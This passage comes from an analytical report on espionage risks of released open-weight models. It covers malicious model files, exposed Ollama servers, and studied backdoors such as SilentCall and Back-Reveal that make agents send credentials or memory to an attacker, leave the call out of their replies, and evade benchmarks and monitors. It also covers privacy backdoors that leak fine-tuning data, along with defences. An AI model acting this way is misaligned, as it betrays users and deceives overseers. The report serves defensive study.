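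Fedasiuk describes the larger figure as 352,000 suspicious files and uses it to argue that poisoned models are already a well-established problem. The figure counts issues, not files, with about seven for each model that had any. More importantly, Protect AI flags anything that could run code, whatever the code is for, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. That is a sensible policy for a scanner but a poor basis for counting attacks. Hugging Face also cautions in *Third-party scanner* that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

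Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found them harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a popular program for recognising objects in pictures, and used an ordinary Python function that an attacker could also misuse. The researchers also inspected 685 files that had no scan result and found those harmless too.

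But they looked only at repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and an attacker's upload may be removed or ignored long before it becomes that popular. All three existing scanners that the researchers tested failed to read seven example attacks, which hide the pickle instructions in packaging that the loading software opens but a scanner does not. The researchers' own scanner did much better. It uses a language model to judge what each suspicious instruction is for. They chose DeepSeek V4 Flash, which they accessed through a separate hosting company.

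Malicious models exist. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier research on pickle files that stole passwords or gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. But nobody has a reliable count of such models, and the published totals do not measure espionage. A scanner can detect that a file is able to run a command, but that is weak evidence of who wrote it or whether any government would receive the results.

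### Servers left open to the internet

Adopters who host a model themselves are responsible for security, and many are careless. Ollama, one of the most popular programs for running models locally, accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but SentinelOne explains that changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. Ollama has no password check of its own, so anyone who finds an open server can use it.

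Estimates of the number of open servers vary enormously:

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) | Open Ollama servers, February 2026 | 12,269 |
| insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | Ollama servers in a search engine for internet devices, April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| SentinelOne | Ollama servers seen at any time during 293 days | 175,108 |
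| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) | Public services running any of 15 programs | 320,102 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. SentinelOne, working with the internet-scanning company Censys, counted every server it saw over almost ten months. Of these, 36% appeared only once, and only about 23,000 were persistently present. Home internet connections often change address, so some machines may have been counted several times. The number of Ollama servers at any one moment seems to be in the low tens of thousands.

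The trend is even harder to measure. In September 2025, the security group Cisco Talos found 1,139 servers with the same search that returned over 25,000 in April 2026, but insecurestack attributes part of the increase to better indexing by the search engine. Scanners can also mistake other services for models. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) recommends confirming that a model is there, since an open port is weak evidence of one.

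A visitor to an open Ollama server can list its models and query them at the owner's expense, but can't necessarily see anyone's conversations. According to LeakIX, visitors can sometimes also copy an organisation's fine-tuned weights, which may have absorbed text from its private records. SentinelOne found that 48% of servers advertised support for tool calls, which shows that the model can write a tool call but not that anyone has connected a tool to it. If the owner has connected the model to internal documents, a visitor may be able to learn what they say by asking for a summary.

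Chat programs built around a model often store conversations. The security company Intruder collected about two million internet addresses with names that suggested AI, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm", and found many systems that had been left as installed, with no login. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one of them exposed a user's entire conversation history.

In May 2026, researchers at the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw that let strangers read the memory of an Ollama server without logging in. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) says that the leaked memory contained users' prompts, the model's standing instructions, and environment variables, where administrators often keep passwords. Cyera estimated that the flaw could affect 300,000 servers, which looks high compared with most of the scans. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026), the flaw was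 in the code that reads GGUF files. A file format that holds only data therefore doesn't protect against bugs in the program that reads it. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1.

Strangers look for these servers. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, the security analyst Stevens (2026) describes repeatedly finding that question in the logs of a decoy server. Whoever sent it was checking whether a model would reply, probably to use it for free.

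The releasing state can run the same scans as anyone else, but its power over the developer gives it no special access. Chinese users have at least as much to worry about as Americans. Nearly a third of the servers SentinelOne found were in China, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*, and any foreign intelligence agency could have found them too.

### One model in five set-ups

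Suppose an engineering firm in Lyon wants DeepSeek V4 to help its staff write bids for contracts. It might also want to fine-tune the model on its past bids, which contain its prices. The table shows who would see what, assuming the firm has blocked unauthorized access to its server and loaded no malicious code.

| Set-up | Prompts and answers | Identity | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek | DeepSeek sees each employee's account | The app offers no fine-tuning |
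| DeepSeek's API | DeepSeek | DeepSeek sees the firm's account, but usually not which employee is asking | DeepSeek, if it offers fine-tuning and the firm uploads its bids |
| DeepSeek V4 on another company's cloud | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | The cloud provider |
| The firm's own server, connected to the internet | The firm, and any outside service that a tool contacts | The firm; the hub has a record of the download | The firm |
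| The firm's own server, disconnected | The firm | The firm; the hub has a record of the download | The firm |

Moving from the app to the API hides individual employees from DeepSeek, but DeepSeek still receives any draft bid they paste in, and Chinese agencies can demand the draft from the company.

The cloud arrangement keeps the firm's requests from reaching DeepSeek, provided the cloud company runs the weights itself. Fedasiuk says startups commonly save money by passing customers' requests to servers in China, so the firm should ask where the model runs and get the answer in the contract. An American provider would be subject to American legal demands instead, which may or may not be better for a French company that competes with American firms.

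If the firm runs the model on its own connected server, neither DeepSeek nor a cloud provider receives the bids. The remaining risks come mostly from the firm's own choices, such as which tools it connects and whether it leaves the server open to outside access. An administrator could quickly turn off vLLM's usage reports, but the firewall deserves more time.

Disconnecting the server protects the firm from most mistakes of this kind. Someone downloads the weights on another computer, checks that they are in safetensors format, and carries them over on a drive. If a hostile file got through, it could damage the server but could not send the bids anywhere. Outside the building, the download would leave little more than an entry in a hub's log, among the entries for everyone else who downloaded DeepSeek V4 that week.

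## Could a released model be built to send out its user's data?

A released model could be built to send out its user's data if the user connects it to tools that run without supervision. In 2026 two research teams trained open-weight models to do this in the laboratory, and the models still did their ordinary work well. American officials fear that Chinese developers might hide something similar in their releases, though Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* adds that there has never been solid evidence of this.

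These attacks need no booby-trapped file or custom code, because the backdoor is in the weights. A release could contain only safetensors files, pass every malware scan and still carry the backdoor.

### From text to action

On the lawyer's laptop, even a chat model trained to steal contracts could only put text on the screen. But the lawyer could unknowingly carry out the theft by acting on that text. For example, if the model writes a small program for sorting files and the lawyer runs it without reading it, the program can do anything the lawyer's account can do.

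Agent software automatically runs the model's tool calls with the user's permissions and, unless someone has added further checks, without confirming that the user would want them. Whoever trained the model can therefore build commands into it that run months later on strangers' computers.

People have taken up agents quickly. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) reports that in March 2026 millions of users in China connected OpenClaw, a free program that lets a model act on a computer, to Qwen and other Chinese models. OpenClaw can run commands in a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits which files and programs they can reach. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that, according to OpenClaw's documentation, the sandbox is off by default.

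### What has to go right for the collector

Take the engineering firm in Lyon again, and suppose it now has an agent that drafts bids using a hostile model. For a bid to reach an intelligence agency, four conditions have to hold at the same moment:

- The trigger comes up in real use. If the developer chose something too rare, the backdoor never fires, and if it is too common, testers run into it.
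- The agent can reach something sensitive, such as the firm's past prices, stored passwords or its notes on earlier conversations.
- The hostile call runs without anyone stopping it.
- The call has a route out to the collector, who has to be there to receive the data and make sense of it.

Matsuoka counts the receiver as a separate fifth condition and makes the same basic point, that removing any one of them prevents the leak. If T stands for the trigger, D for data within reach, A for a call that runs without approval and R for the route out, the probability of a leak is

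P(leak) = P(T) × P(D | T) × P(A | T, D) × P(R | T, D, A)

where each factor assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Imagine 1,000 organisations running agents on the hostile model. Say the trigger comes up in 2% of them, half of those agents can reach something worth stealing, 60% of the remainder run calls without approval, and half of those have an open route. The collector gets data from 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 organisations.

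These inputs are invented, but real developers also control little beyond the first factor. Adopters decide what the agent can read, whether anyone approves its calls and what it can contact. These decisions tend to go together, because an agent is most useful when it can read everything, work unattended and use the internet. An enthusiastic start-up may therefore meet every remaining condition and a defence ministry none.

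Users tend to review an agent's calls less carefully over time. They may check every call in the first week, then switch to automatic approval after a few hundred correct ones and read the agent's summary instead. A backdoor that stays inactive for months is therefore more likely to go unnoticed when it activates.

Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, showed that restricting an agent's network access may not be enough to stop a leak.

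### SilentCall: a backdoor that waits for a date

In *SilentCall* (September 2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and two colleagues at the company Armada acted as a publisher who wants to steal from users. They fine-tuned two small Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on conversations in which an assistant does software jobs through tool calls.

Each conversation came in two copies. In the harmless copy, the system date fell before a chosen year, and the assistant made only the calls the job required. In the poisoned copy, the date fell in that year, and the assistant made one extra call, which would send the user's credentials to the attacker. The copies were otherwise identical, including the closing reply, which did not mention the extra call. The researchers also trained a comparison model on the harmless copies alone.

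The researchers made six poisoned versions in all, because they also tried adding a second stage of training that rewarded the attack directly. This hardly changed the results, since ordinary fine-tuning had already taught the models to carry out the attack.

The researchers tested the models on 1,000 new requests, giving each request once with the trigger date and once with an earlier date. The poisoned models made the hostile call on 99.6% to 99.9% of requests with the trigger date and on at most 0.6% with the earlier date. In at least 95% of the cases where the backdoor fired, the models also made the call the user wanted, so the work got done as usual.

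None of the replies mentioned the hostile call. When the researchers put the same call into the history of the original, unpoisoned model, it mentioned the call in over 90% of its replies, so the omission came from the training. The replies in the training data all left the call out, and the models reproduced that pattern without being rewarded for concealment. A user who relies on the agent's account of its own work would not find out about the call.

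Benchmarks also failed to reveal the backdoor. On 18 standard tests, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models stayed within 0.6 points of the original's average. The smaller ones fell 5.9 to 6.6 points below their originals' averages, but Pallakonda and colleagues report that poisoned and harmless fine-tunes score alike, so a buyer would probably attribute the drop to fine-tuning. Safety benchmarks failed for the same reason as the others, because they measure how a model behaves on ordinary requests, which don't activate the backdoor.

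A model has no clock and gets the date only if the software writes it into the instructions, so this trigger would never fire in an agent that left the date out. Pallakonda and colleagues also tested only one hostile call, one trigger and one family of small models. But others have reached similar results by different means. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents act against their users.

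### Catching the call before it runs

The backdoor's one unavoidable weakness is that the hostile call must appear as text before it can do harm. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that reads every call at that point.

The monitor works in two stages. A very small model, with 66 million weights, sorts each call into safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. Critical calls then go to a larger language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. Among 10,007 harmless and hostile calls, the version the researchers recommend caught every hostile one. It wrongly flagged 1.73% of the harmless calls and added about half a second per call on average.

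Among 10,000 harmless calls, that rate produces 10,000 × 0.0173 = 173 false alarms. The other versions compare as follows:

| Monitor | Harmless calls flagged | False alarms per 10,000 harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 16.35% | 1,635 |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as the judge | 1.73% | 173 |
| With OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as the judge | 0.67% | 67 |

OpenAI's model gives the fewest false alarms, but it is hosted, so conversations must be sent to OpenAI to be checked. A firm that runs its own model to keep confidential information in-house would therefore be sharing some of that information with OpenAI.

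Whether 173 false alarms are too many depends on who receives them. The fifty developers in the earlier coding example sent 5,000 requests a day in total, which would produce 173 false alarms every two days if each request led to one tool call. A security officer who had to investigate 87 a day would have little time for anything else. If each alarm went to the developer whose agent made the call, each developer would get fewer than two a day on average, which seems bearable. But people might stop reading them, because if one real theft took place in those two days, only one alarm in 174 would be genuine.

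The perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor recognises one hostile call in different conversations, because every hostile call in the pool was that same call. The researchers say that detecting a variety of calls would be a separate test. They are also publishing the monitor, which helps defenders but lets attackers practise evading it.

Anyone who has the weights can also look for the backdoor by raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random and sometimes produces the hostile call without its trigger. At a temperature of 2, the poisoned models made the hostile call on 2.1% to 4.1% of ordinary requests, while the comparison model never made it in 12,000 trials. But the researchers knew exactly which call to look for. Someone testing an unfamiliar model would have to pick an unknown hostile call out of thousands of odd but harmless ones, and nobody has yet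 tried that with this method.

The third method that worked compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it was built from. By the researchers' measure, the poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original as the comparison model had. The method requires knowing how the publisher trained the suspect model, which a dishonest publisher can lie about. It also requires a clean original, and there would be none if Alibaba or Meta put a backdoor into a model before first releasing it. The method therefore suits hubs that check derivative models better than governments that worry about the original developer.

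### Back-Reveal: a backdoor that waits for a topic

A trigger date is a crude way to choose victims because every affected agent starts leaking at about the same time. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) instead uses the subject of the conversation as the trigger. In its scenario, called Back-Reveal, an attacker publishes a model tuned for a particular profession or hobby. People in that field download it and connect it to two common tools, a search tool and a memory that stores facts about the user between conversations.

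The trigger is a combination of up to five terms that people in the field would naturally use. When a question contains all of them, the agent retrieves any information about the user from its memory, such as name, location and contact details. It sends this to the attacker's server in a call that looks like routine research, then answers the question helpfully.

Zhang and Pei tested the backdoor on three subjects: livestreaming, care for people with Alzheimer's disease, and AI coursework. They used three models with 7 to 20 billion weights, made by Alibaba, Mistral and OpenAI, and gave each version 1,000 questions with the trigger and 5,000 general ones without it. The backdoor fired on more than 94% of the triggered questions in every case. With triggers of two or three terms, it misfired on at most 0.3% of the general questions. Scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than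 1%.

The attacker's server can also reply with what looks like a search result. The reply contains real information, along with hints that lead the agent to ask the user for details the attacker still lacks. Two widely used filters are supposed to catch hostile instructions in retrieved text, but 81% to 87% of these replies got past the search ranking and a filter.

Zhang and Pei estimated how the loss could grow over a conversation by calculation, not by observing real users. They imagined a profile with ten fields and assumed that each successful turn leaks up to two new ones. A turn succeeds if the backdoor fires (97%) and the server's reply gets past the filters (81% with the stricter one), which gives a probability of about 0.79. Five turns would then leak about 2 × 5 × 0.79 = 7.9 fields, close to their published figure of 7.8.

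That figure is an upper bound, because it assumes a user who answers every follow-up question. If the user has a 75% chance of continuing to cooperate at each turn, Zhang and Pei put the loss at 5.2 fields. At 50% it is 2.6, and at 25% it is 0.8. Even these estimates look high, because the formula they give for less cooperative users produces only about half to two thirds of the published numbers when used with their measured rates. In that formula, the leak ends at the first turn that fails. The loss probably grows over a conversation, but more slowly than the headline result suggests.

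The filters failed because they inspect the agent's inputs, and the leak happens through its outgoing calls. Zhang and Pei therefore recommend limiting agents to approved addresses and checking outgoing calls for material taken from memory. They would also require explicit permission before an agent could both read private data and contact the outside world in one chain of calls. In Lyon, the agent that reads past bids could not also search the web without that permission. They have not tested these defences, but each removes one of the four conditions and none depends on knowing the trigger.

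### Would an intelligence service want to use this?

An agency with power over a developer could order it to put a backdoor into its next release. The security company Origin looked for public evidence that any state supplies its developers with a ready-made backdoor and found none. There are good reasons why an agency might not give such an order.

Anyone can download a publicly released model, including the people best equipped to examine it, and nobody can recall it. The operator of a hosted model can plant a malicious change and remove it a day later, leaving outsiders with nothing to study. Released weights stay on thousands of disks for years, so researchers can re-examine them with each new method. Some of those methods look promising. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), for example, reports that frontier AI agents can detect some very small hostile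 edits.

Scale also works against the spy. Suppose that agents running a popular model handle a million requests a day. A misfire rate of 0.1%, which is about the best that Zhang and Pei measured, would send 1,000 stray calls a day to the collector from people the agency never meant to target. If each call had a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching the eye of someone who understood it, the chance of discovery on the first day would be

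1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Neither experiment was large enough to show that a backdoor can misfire rarely enough to go unnoticed in a release of this size. Even if a test found no misfires in 5,000 requests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.06%, which at a million requests a day would mean 600 stray calls.

Outsiders do notice when a released model tries to send out data. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere reported one blocked upload attempt by a Qwen model. Within three days, Check Point had replayed the moment 64 times, as described in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). A backdoor was still only a hypothesis, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026).

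A single confirmed backdoor would badly hurt China, probably by driving foreign customers away from every Chinese developer, including those that had nothing to do with it. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, explains that Chinese companies release their weights partly to win acceptance abroad. A product director at Z.ai said in 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models."

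Chinese intelligence also has easier options, several of which Remler lists. Many people use the hosted services anyway. Chinese organisations must report security flaws to the government before disclosing them publicly, so the security services learn early of weaknesses they could exploit. American government testers found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were twelve times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. An agency that exploits ordinary weaknesses like these can also deny having put them there.

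A backdoor could still reach people whom the other methods miss. Organisations that run their own weights do so to protect data that never reaches hosted services. In July 2026, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to investigate a break-in. According to Uren, its agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events and traced which credentials the intruder had touched. Nothing suggests that GLM 5.2 contains a backdoor. But if it had one triggered by the topic of computer break-ins, this job would have supplied the trigger, and the data would have been worth stealing. Whether the theft succeeded would then have depended on what the agents could do unchecked and what they could contact.

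A narrow trigger also makes a backdoor less likely to be discovered. If it fired only 20 times, with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of detection each time, the chance of it ever being detected would be about 2%. Fedasiuk argues that security teams who do not know what they are looking for would find such a backdoor extremely hard to detect, and SilentCall's benchmark results support this. A state could also spend far more on suppressing misfires than two small research teams could. IAPS's *AI Integrity* describes simple trigger backdoors as already feasible and predicts that a coordinated state campaign could achieve more damaging and better hidden results than a lone individual.

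An agency might also accept being caught. If a government expected a war, it could save a backdoor for the first day of fighting, when its companies' reputation abroad would matter much less. It would have to time this well, because adopters often replace their models.

The case against using a released model for bulk collection seems much stronger. A backdoor in a flagship release makes sense only for a few very valuable targets, and an intelligence agency cannot make them download the model, give it access to their secrets and leave it unsupervised. The targets it wants most are also the most likely to keep their machines disconnected from the internet.

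As with malicious custom code, a doctored derivative model would suit an agency better than a doctored official release, and any state could publish one. For example, an agency could use an invented company name to upload a version of Qwen tuned for naval engineering, which would attract the people it wanted to target. Far fewer people would examine this model than an official Qwen release, and Alibaba's reputation would suffer less if someone exposed it.

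## Could a released model be built to leak the data it is later fine-tuned on?

A developer can tamper with a model before release so that the private data an adopter later fine-tunes it on becomes much easier to recover. Several research teams have done this in the laboratory since 2024. The attack works even if the adopter fine-tunes the model on a machine with no network connection, because the finished weights carry the data out.

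Suppose the engineering firm in Lyon fine-tunes a tampered model on its past bids, using its disconnected server so that no data leaves the building. A year later, the firm puts the fine-tuned model on its public website to answer questions from potential clients. The original developer can then visit the website and type an instruction that makes the model repeat parts of those bids. If the developer works with an intelligence agency, the agency gets the material without breaking into the firm's network.

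Researchers call such a change a privacy backdoor. Like the backdoors in SilentCall and Back-Reveal, it can be stored in the weights. It works without an agent, tools or a gap in the firewall, but only if the adopter fine-tunes the model on private records and then lets outsiders use it.

### The first privacy backdoors

Two teams introduced the idea in 2024, in papers that share the main title *Privacy Backdoors*. Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered model weights so that they could later reconstruct individual fine-tuning examples.

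Fine-tuning adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of examples, and the adjustments from thousands of examples normally blur together. Feng and Tramèr set up small parts of the network, which they call data traps, to stay inactive until a rare example sets one off. The simplest trap has a list of weights w and a constant b. If the example is a list of numbers x, the training step changes them by

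Δw = −ηgx and Δb = −ηg

where η is the size of the step and g measures how much the trap's output affected the model's error. Dividing the first change by the second gives x exactly. For instance, if x is (3, 5) and ηg is 0.2, the weights change by (−0.6, −1.0) and the constant by −0.2, and the division returns (3, 5).

The trap then has to shut so that later examples don't overwrite the first. In this design, it shuts if the model misclassifies the captured example, which has a probability of about 1 − 1/C when there are C categories. One of the image models had 64 traps and ten categories, so even perfectly tuned traps would keep only about 64 × 0.9 ≈ 58 pictures.

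The method recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples from small image and text models, including the question "how is easter sunday's date determined?" It also made the models less accurate, and a trap that failed to shut could ruin a model. The attacker had to read the fine-tuned weights, so the adopter would have to publish them or have them stolen. When Feng and Tramèr could only send inputs and see outputs, they could reconstruct examples only from a very simple model. All the models they tested classified inputs rather than generating text.

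Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, extended data traps to models that generate text and reconstructed 59% to 79% of the training examples. Their attack targets federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train a model together without pooling their records. A central server sends out the component to be trained and collects the changes to its weights, so a malicious server can both plant the traps and read them. A developer that only publishes weights never receives those changes, so this version of the attack is mainly a concern for consortium members who don't trust whoever runs the server.

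The other 2024 paper, *Privacy Backdoors* by Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, describes an attack that makes membership inference easier. Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data, so the attacker must already have the text. For language models, the researchers chose target texts in advance and trained the model to memorise them before release. Later fine-tuning reinforces the model's memory of any targets that are also in the adopter's data, while its memory of the others fades. The attacker can then tell which targets were in that data from the probabilities the model gives to their words.

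In one experiment, Wen and colleagues mixed personal details into the fine-tuning text, with ten copies of each. They then used a test to identify which texts were in the fine-tuning data, set to wrongly flag 1% of those that were absent. The test detected 4.9% of the texts that were present when the model was clean and 87.4% when they had tampered with it.

Suppose an intelligence agency has 1,000 personal records, and a clinic has used 100 of them in fine-tuning. With a clean model, the test would find about 5 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900. With the tampered model, it would find about 87 and still wrongly flag about 9, so the agency could be fairly confident about anyone flagged. But the agency would learn only that the clinic held those records, which the agency already had.

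The attack also needs the model's probability scores, which many services hide or restrict. It found 44.8% of the texts when the service showed only the five most likely tokens, and 32.6% when the adopter used LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

### Recovering thousands of questions through a chat window

An attacker with none of the private text and no access to the weights can still recover much of the data an adopter trained on. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on four models from Alibaba and Meta with 3 to 32 billion weights.

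Acting as the developer, the researchers trained each model on 5,000 public query-and-answer examples. They added a secret instruction to repeat, word for word, a query from the model's training that began with a given word. The model also learned to say when no query began with that word. This training did not lower the models' general performance, so an adopter comparing benchmark scores would see nothing wrong.

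The researchers then took the adopter's role and fine-tuned the models on 5,000 different examples, either general requests or a mixture that included financial questions. Fewer than 0.3% of the queries in these examples had appeared in the first stage. When the researchers gave the secret instruction again, the models produced queries from the adopter's data. The first stage had taught the models to connect the instruction with training queries in general, and fine-tuning on new queries did not remove that connection.

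| Test | Queries recovered word for word | Number out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, 7 billion weights | 9.1% | 455 |
| Tampered model of the same size | 39.6% | 1,980 |
| Best result without knowing the opening words | 76.3% | 3,815 |
| Tampered model with 32 billion weights, opening words known | 94.9% | 4,745 |

The first two rows give the fairest measure of the tampering's effect. Elsewhere the paper gives 5.0% for what looks like the same clean model, so the backdoor multiplied the yield by four to eight, depending on which figure is used. Even the clean model leaked hundreds of queries, because fine-tuned models memorise some of their training text.

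The third row describes the most realistic attack, in which the collector guesses how the private queries begin. The 50 most common opening words in public datasets covered 88.5% of the general queries and 96.4% of the financial set. The fourth row assumes that the collector knows every opening word and how many queries begin with each, which a real collector would not know.

Both high figures also took a very large number of requests. In the realistic test, Zhang and colleagues tried 50 to 300 opening words and requested up to 2,000 outputs for each one they kept, for a maximum of 100,000 to 600,000 outputs. The 94.9% result took 1 million outputs, 200 for each of the 5,000 private queries. The 39.6% result took only 15,000.

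The recovered queries are also mixed with invented ones. When the researchers supplied real opening words, only about 20% to 50% of a typical output matched the beginning of a real query. A collector can't check the outputs against the real queries, although real queries tend to recur more often than invented ones. The results may be good enough for learning what a bank's customers worry about, but not for relying on a single account number.

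How much the theft matters depends on whether the secret is in the queries or the answers. Zhang and colleagues recover only the queries, which they argue are more valuable than the answers because a strong model can write new answers to them. That is true of a carefully designed set of maths problems, but if the firm in Lyon trains on pairs of client requests and finished bids, its prices are in the answers. A collector who had recovered a client's request could give it to the fine-tuned model and might get something close to the original bid, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

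The collector also has to know which public chatbots were built on the tampered model, which adopters may not disclose. To identify them, the researchers planted a second phrase that triggers a fixed, meaningless reply. After fine-tuning, a Qwen model gave that reply 99% of the time and a Llama model 81% of the time, so a collector could identify a chatbot built on the tampered model with a few questions.

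### The training setting behind the leak

The attack succeeds because of a choice in the fine-tuning software that many adopters never notice. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the text it is supposed to learn. For a sequence of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, the loss is

L = −Σ_t m_t log p(y_t | all earlier tokens)

where m_t is 1 if the software counts token t and 0 if it leaves that token out. An adopter who wants a model that answers questions needs m_t = 1 only for the answers. But if the software also counts the queries, the model learns to reproduce them, although nobody will ever need it to write the customer's half of the conversation.

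Setting m_t to 0 for the queries is called masking. As Raschka explains, the model still receives a masked query as input when it learns the answer, but it no longer has to predict the query. When Zhang and colleagues masked the queries, the average match between a tampered model's outputs and the private data fell from 29.8% to 5.2%. A clean model without masking scored 13.4%, so masking more than offset the backdoor's effect.

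Masking takes little effort, and many adopters already use it to focus training on the model's answers. Axolotl is a common fine-tuning tool, and its *Template-free prompt construction* calls the setting one of the tool's most popular features. OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave query tokens a default weight of 0.01, according to *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024), until it removed the option in January 2024.

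Zhang and colleagues used an early-2025 version of Hugging Face's TRL library, which by default trained the model to reproduce every token. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, TRL now trains the model to reproduce only the answers if the adopter supplies the data as query-answer pairs. For data stored as chat conversations, TRL still trains on everything, including the user's messages, unless the adopter turns on a setting called assistant_only_loss. A company that fine-tunes on its customer-service chats with the default settings is therefore still training the model to reproduce what its customers wrote.

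Masking can't help if the Lyon firm trains the model on its old bids as plain documents. Such documents have no queries to mask, so the model learns to reproduce the whole text. The 2025 experiments did not cover this case, although Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that extracted plain text under conditions more favourable to the attacker.

Masking also does not protect against every privacy backdoor. Feng and Tramèr recovered text from models whose only task was to choose a category, and which had not been trained to reproduce their inputs.

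### Other defences and their costs

An adopter could look for the backdoor by asking the fine-tuned model for its training queries and checking the outputs against the real data. Zhang and colleagues found that this works if the secret instruction is an ordinary sentence. In that case, a differently worded request recovered 26.7% of the queries from the tampered model and 4.6% from a clean one. But when the secret instruction was a meaningless string of letters, the adopter's request recovered only 6.2%, while the real instruction still recovered 35.9%, or 1,795 queries.

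The tampered model's outputs matched the private data more closely with each fine-tuning pass through it, until the effect levelled off after seven or eight passes. Using LoRA or compressing the model to 8 bits per weight made little difference to the leak, and extra safety training did not stop it.

Fine-tuning on unrelated data seems to weaken some backdoors. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that makes a model reveal the hidden instructions its operator has given it. Further training on a news-sorting task cut the backdoor's success rate to about 40%. The model sorted news almost exactly as well as one without the backdoor, so its accuracy did not reveal that the backdoor had survived.

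Differential privacy is the only defence here that comes with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the software limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise to each step. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number called the privacy budget, ε. Except for a small allowed chance of failure, seeing the model can multiply a collector's estimate of the odds that a record was in the training data by at most e^ε. A collector who starts at 50% could reach about 73% if ε is 1, but 99.97% if ε is 8.

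In the test by Zhang and colleagues, differential privacy cut the average match from 50.9% to around 1%. It also cut accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 14.0% to 4.6% with the loosest privacy budget and 1.2% with the strictest, and training took about one and a half times as much time and memory. Competition maths may be an unusually hard test, since a single mistake spoils an answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found a smaller but still serious loss, with a privacy budget of 4 removing more than half of what the model had gained from fine-tuning.

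A budget of 100, the loosest that Zhang and colleagues tried, stopped their attack almost as well as the strict ones, even though it guarantees practically nothing. But a loose budget may not stop other attacks. Feng and Tramèr built backdoors specifically to get past the noise, and a membership test then leaked nearly as much as the mathematical guarantee allows. They warn that budgets above about 8, which companies have used in real products, are unsafe if the adopter does not trust the original model.

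Adopters should also remove names and numbers from their data before training, but *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites research in which attackers worked out the missing details from the surrounding text. The paper proposes a different protection, with its own guarantee, that is meant to preserve more of the model's usefulness than differential privacy does.

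### Code that picks out the secrets

Tampered weights are a poor way to steal a password, because the model has to memorise a random string that may appear only once in the training data, and the collector doesn't know what prompt would retrieve it. Li and colleagues, at Nanjing University, avoided both problems by putting the attack in the custom code that comes with some models.

This code runs on the adopter's machine throughout fine-tuning. It recognises secrets by their format, such as a long string that follows a label for an access key. It then adds hidden training examples that tie each secret to a number, and repeats them until the model memorises them. Once the adopter puts the model online, the attacker asks for the secrets by number. Each secret comes with a check code that lets the attacker tell a genuine one from an invented one. Zhang and colleagues could not reliably make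 that distinction for their queries.

The researchers tested this with a Llama model of 3 billion weights on programming, medical questions and email summaries. They planted fake secrets amounting to 0.37% of the text, roughly the proportion of sensitive material in a collection of real company emails. The attack recovered 98.4% to 100% of the secrets exactly, while the model's performance fell by less than 3%. Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none, which is unsurprising because they designed it for ordinary questions.

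A small model can memorise only so much in this way. When secrets made up 0.68% of the text, the success rate fell to 67%, though it was 85% for a model with 8 billion weights. Even the lower rate would probably be enough for an agency seeking a ministry's passwords.

Real training data does contain such secrets. Li and colleagues point to a 2024 inspection in which South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

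No line in this code sends data out. The code only does arithmetic on the training data, as model code is supposed to. Four standard scanning tools did not flag it. Li and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro review the code 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times, and neither ever identified the theft. Training took 13.8% longer, which few adopters would notice without a clean run for comparison. The researchers accept that an expert who traced the data flow by hand might find the attack.

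This makes a disconnected server less reassuring. A hostile program on the Lyon server can write parts of the bids into the weights, and the firm itself may later move those weights off the server. Differential privacy would not reliably help, because the malicious code could switch it off.

Refusing to run custom code would stop the attack, but many good models need it. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generating models on Hugging Face require custom code. An adopter who needs such a model can wait until the standard libraries include their own code for its design, or at least remove passwords from the training data first.

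### The collector has to reach the finished model

All these attacks put private data into a model and leave the collector to get it out again.

| Attack | What the collector needs afterwards | What it recovers |
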